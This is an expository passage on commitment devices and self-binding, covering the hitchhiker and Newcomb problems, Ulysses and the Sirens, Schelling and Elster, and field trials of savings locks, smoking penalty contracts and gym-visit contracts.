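The hitchhiker could arrange beforehand to lose more by keeping his $1,000 than by paying it. Suppose that before his trip he left $2,000 with a friend, and told the friend to give it away if the hitchhiker ever broke a promise to pay a rescuer. Once he was home, keeping the $1,000 would cost him $2,000, so he would pay even if he still followed causal decision theory.

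Removing or penalising the other options is called binding, and the classic example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to shipwreck. On the advice of the enchantress Circe, he has his crew block their ears, tie him to the mast and refuse any order to change course. When he hears the song he wants to steer towards it, but the ropes and the crew's refusal prevent him. A resolution, a personal rule or an if-then plan would have left the choice to him.

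The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about binding in 1956 as a way to influence other people. A general who burns the bridges behind his army makes his threat to stand and fight more believable, because the enemy can see that he can't retreat. At about the same time, Strotz wrote about people who bind their own later selves. The hitchhiker needs both to influence the driver and to bind a later self. In the 1970s Schelling applied his ideas about bargaining to smoking and dieting, which he treated as contests between two selves in one person.

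Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made binding into a general account of how imperfectly rational people can "achieve rationality by indirect means". As Verbeek explains, Elster thinks that people bind themselves when they act now to leave themselves fewer options later. Binding must also be easier than resisting the temptation. For Elster, preferring an option means choosing it when it is available. On this view, nobody can choose against a present preference, so he recommends changing the options instead.

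### Locks, penalties and pledges

A rope or a safe with a timer removes an option. A penalty leaves the option available but makes it less attractive, so it works only if it is large enough. At the moment of choice, the person with a k of 1 per day values 30 units now at 30 and 100 units in three days at 25. An immediate fine of more than 5 units for taking the 30 units would make the person prefer to wait. A fine due three days later would have to be more than 20 units, because the person discounts fines as well as rewards.

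People can also make a pledge backed only by their reputation. Elster's example is a smoker who tells her friends she is giving up, so that they will make snide remarks if she starts again. She can't set the size of this penalty, and kind friends may not impose it.

Enforcement seems to make scheduling more effective. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes an online learning platform that let learners in only if they had booked a study session. The scheme made study more regular, whereas an earlier trial of scheduling without enforcement found no effect. The settings differed, and the platform also checked whether learners kept their bookings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the barrier. The learners hadn't chosen the barrier themselves. To find out what happens when people bind themselves, researchers have to offer them a commitment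 device and see who takes it.

### Savings and smoking in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account called SEED with a small bank on the island of Mindanao. Account holders could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or a total they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction on withdrawals was all the bank added. Account holders did not have to pay in more after the opening deposit.

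The same bank later offered smokers a contract called CARES, which penalised smoking. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe it in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers paid money into an account for six months, usually through a collector who visited every week, and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. On average they put in about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

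In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people with another bank on Mindanao. Bank marketers encouraged all of them to draw up a savings plan with a purpose, a target, a date and a schedule of equal deposits. Half could then make the schedule binding by choosing a penalty that would go to charity if they missed their deposits. A quarter could instead lock their savings, as in a SEED account. The rest had only the plan and an ordinary account.

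| Device | Took it when offered | Average effect of the offer | What happened to those who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED account | 28% | 411 pesos ($8) more in savings after a year | Half never added to the opening deposit |
| CARES contract | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a nicotine test after a year | 54 of 83 failed the test at six months |
| Binding schedule | 27% | 429 pesos ($10) more in savings by the goal date | 55% defaulted |
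| Locked account in John's trial | 42% | 148 pesos ($3.50) more in savings by the goal date | 79% never added to the opening deposit |

People in John's control group had a plan with a purpose, an amount and a list of dates, but nothing to enforce it. By their goal dates they had saved an average of 27 pesos at the bank, while the median goal was 2,400. The plan did very little on its own, though it might have helped more if they had tied their deposits to a cue in an if-then sentence.

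The SEED trial included a similar group. Marketers visited these clients at home and had them write a savings goal on a certificate, but did not offer them the new account. Their savings did not rise significantly compared with those of clients who got no visit. The evidence that offering the lock raised savings more than the visit alone is mixed. Clients offered the lock saved 288 pesos more on average than clients who got only the visit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all, a statistically significant difference.

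### The effect of the offer and the effect of the device

The effects in the table are averages over everyone the researchers randomly assigned to receive the offer, including the majority who turned it down. This whole group should resemble the control group, but people who accept a device differ from the start from those who refuse it. Among smokers offered CARES, 29 per cent of those who signed had said beforehand that they wanted to stop now, compared with 16 per cent of those who refused. If we compared these two groups later, we would attribute to the contract some of the effect of the signers' stronger wish to stop.

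Researchers can estimate a device's effect on the people who took it by dividing the effect of the offer by the share who accepted. This assumes that the offer had no effect on anyone who refused. In the SEED trial, 24 per cent of the clients assigned to the offer opened an account. The 28 per cent in the table leaves out people who never received the offer. The effect on those who opened an account is therefore about 411/0.24, or 1,715 pesos.

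The lowest estimate of this kind for CARES is 31 percentage points, which looks too high. Only 21 of the 83 signers (25 per cent) passed a surprise test after a year. If those who missed the test were still smoking, the contract cannot have raised the signers' pass rate by more than 25 points, even if none of them would have quit without it. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that the offer may have encouraged some smokers who refused the contract, which would inflate the estimate. The estimate may also be high by chance.

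Even a correct average for people who took a commitment device can mislead someone who is thinking of signing up. In John's trial, the average saved under the binding schedule would be roughly 1,600 pesos, but few people saved close to that amount because most either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed their plan in full.

### Misjudging a later self

John suggests that many of her savers defaulted because they had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. A small penalty can be sensible, since anyone might fall ill or lose their income and have to pay it. The best penalty is therefore the smallest one that works, but people can find it only if they know how tempted they will be.

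Suppose the person with a k of 1 expects it to be 0.9 when the time comes. They predict that they will value the 100 units at 100/3.7 = 27, so they think a fine of 4 units is enough to make them wait. But when the time comes, they value the 100 units at 25, while taking the 30 units and paying the fine is worth 26. They take the 30 units, and their small error in predicting k leaves them 4 units worse off than if they had never agreed to a fine.

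John's own model uses a different discount formula but gives the same result. It also implies that some people who understand themselves perfectly will refuse to sign. If they are very impatient, only a large penalty would work, and the risk of having to pay it through bad luck may outweigh the benefit.

Her data fit this fairly well. Among people who were equally inconsistent in their survey answers, those who seemed more aware of temptation were less likely to sign. When they did sign, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less. More than half of the defaults happened immediately after the account opened, whereas bad luck would presumably have caused defaults throughout the savings period. John also compares her results with other trials, and in most of them fewer than half of the people who took a device did what they had committed to. One exception is Kaur and colleagues' study of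 data-entry workers, who could choose contracts that halved their daily pay if they missed a target. They met the target 97 per cent of the time. The penalty was large, and the workers had set themselves cautious targets.

Demand for commitment devices is usually low. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites 14 studies of penalties in which take-up averaged 22 per cent. In its own trial, borrowers could choose a loan with structured payments at no extra charge, and 11 per cent did. Some people who refuse probably overestimate their self-control, but refusal alone isn't good evidence of this. Others may have no problem to solve, as with the SEED trial's regular savers, who were less likely than other people to open an account. Others may know themselves well enough to expect to default.

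### Contracts to exercise less

Accepting a commitment device may not be good evidence of self-knowledge either. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked members of an American gym to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so choosing it looks like a deliberate attempt to bind oneself, and 49 per cent of members chose it. But the researchers also offered members $80 if they came *fewer* than 12 times, and made similar offers for 8 and 16 visits. Between 27 and 34 per cent of members accepted these contracts to exercise less. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less.

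Few gym members are likely to have wanted both. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudge complicated offers, while others like to say yes, feel pressure to do so, or trust that anyone making an offer has something worthwhile. Random mistakes alone can make an option look more popular than it is. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everybody chooses wrongly one time in ten, 14 per cent will take it (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 95).

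Carrera and colleagues told some gym members how often they had been to the gym and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. These members became more aware of their self-control problems but took fewer contracts to exercise more. If people took contracts because they understood their own weakness, greater awareness might be expected to increase demand. John similarly found that the more aware savers were less likely to sign.

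Confusion is only part of the explanation. Members were willing to pay more for a reward per visit than they expected to earn from it, which suggests that they wanted help to exercise. Members randomly given the 12-visit contract came 3.5 more times. But many people missed their targets, and Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who took the contracts lost between $8 and $19 each on average, after allowing for the benefits of exercise.

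Social pressure could account for some of the results in the Philippines too. A person who agreed to a savings schedule to please a marketer would probably stop as soon as the marketer left, which is when most of the defaults in John's study happened. Social pressure is a less plausible explanation of the CARES results, because 80 per cent of signers paid in more money after opening their accounts.

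### Binding oneself to follow a theory

A causal agent that expects to play Newcomb's game could bind itself before the prediction by depositing $2,000, which it forfeits if it takes both boxes. The arrangement is easy because the agent knows about the game in time and anyone can see which boxes it takes.

A $2,000 forfeit for any departure from functional decision theory would be much harder to arrange. A referee would have to know what the person believed in each case and work out what the theory recommended, and two followers of the theory might disagree about that. Even a nicotine test is imperfect, since a smoker could pass the six-month CARES test by abstaining for a few days. A commitment device can cover many occasions as long as it specifies the act. The hitchhiker's deal with his friend covers any number of rescues, but only because the friend can check whether each rescuer was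 paid.

A device can also enforce a plan that has stopped making sense. If the driver steals the hitchhiker's luggage, the friend will still give away the $2,000 unless the driver gets his $1,000. The bank would release savings from the SEED accounts after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but it had to list these exceptions beforehand and ask for documents. In John's trial, people who locked their savings until they reached a total could not get their money back if they stopped saving early, and the bank's fees for inactive accounts would eventually use it up. A penalty allows more flexibility than a lock because a person can pay it if they have a good enough reason to abandon the plan, but they may also pay it if they are tempted enough.

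Even when a commitment device works, the agent may not be following the theory it wanted to follow. A causal agent that would lose a $2,000 deposit by taking both boxes takes one for ordinary causal reasons, and it will take both in the next game unless it makes another deposit. This doesn't matter to the predictor, but someone who hoped to become a one-boxer still decides as a causal agent.

The trials don't clearly show how much of the new behaviour outlasts the incentive. Clients left the money in 109 of the 110 SEED accounts that reached their chosen date. This may show that they still agreed with the plan, but half of all SEED accounts held only the opening deposit. Among the smokers, 29 passed the test at six months and got their money back, and 14 of them passed again six months later, with no money at stake. Giné and colleagues summarise interviews with three people who had recovered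 their savings. Fear of losing the money had helped one of them refuse the cigarettes that customers kept offering her at the bar where she worked, but she later started smoking again. The other two still didn't smoke, and both thought they would eventually have quit without the contract.
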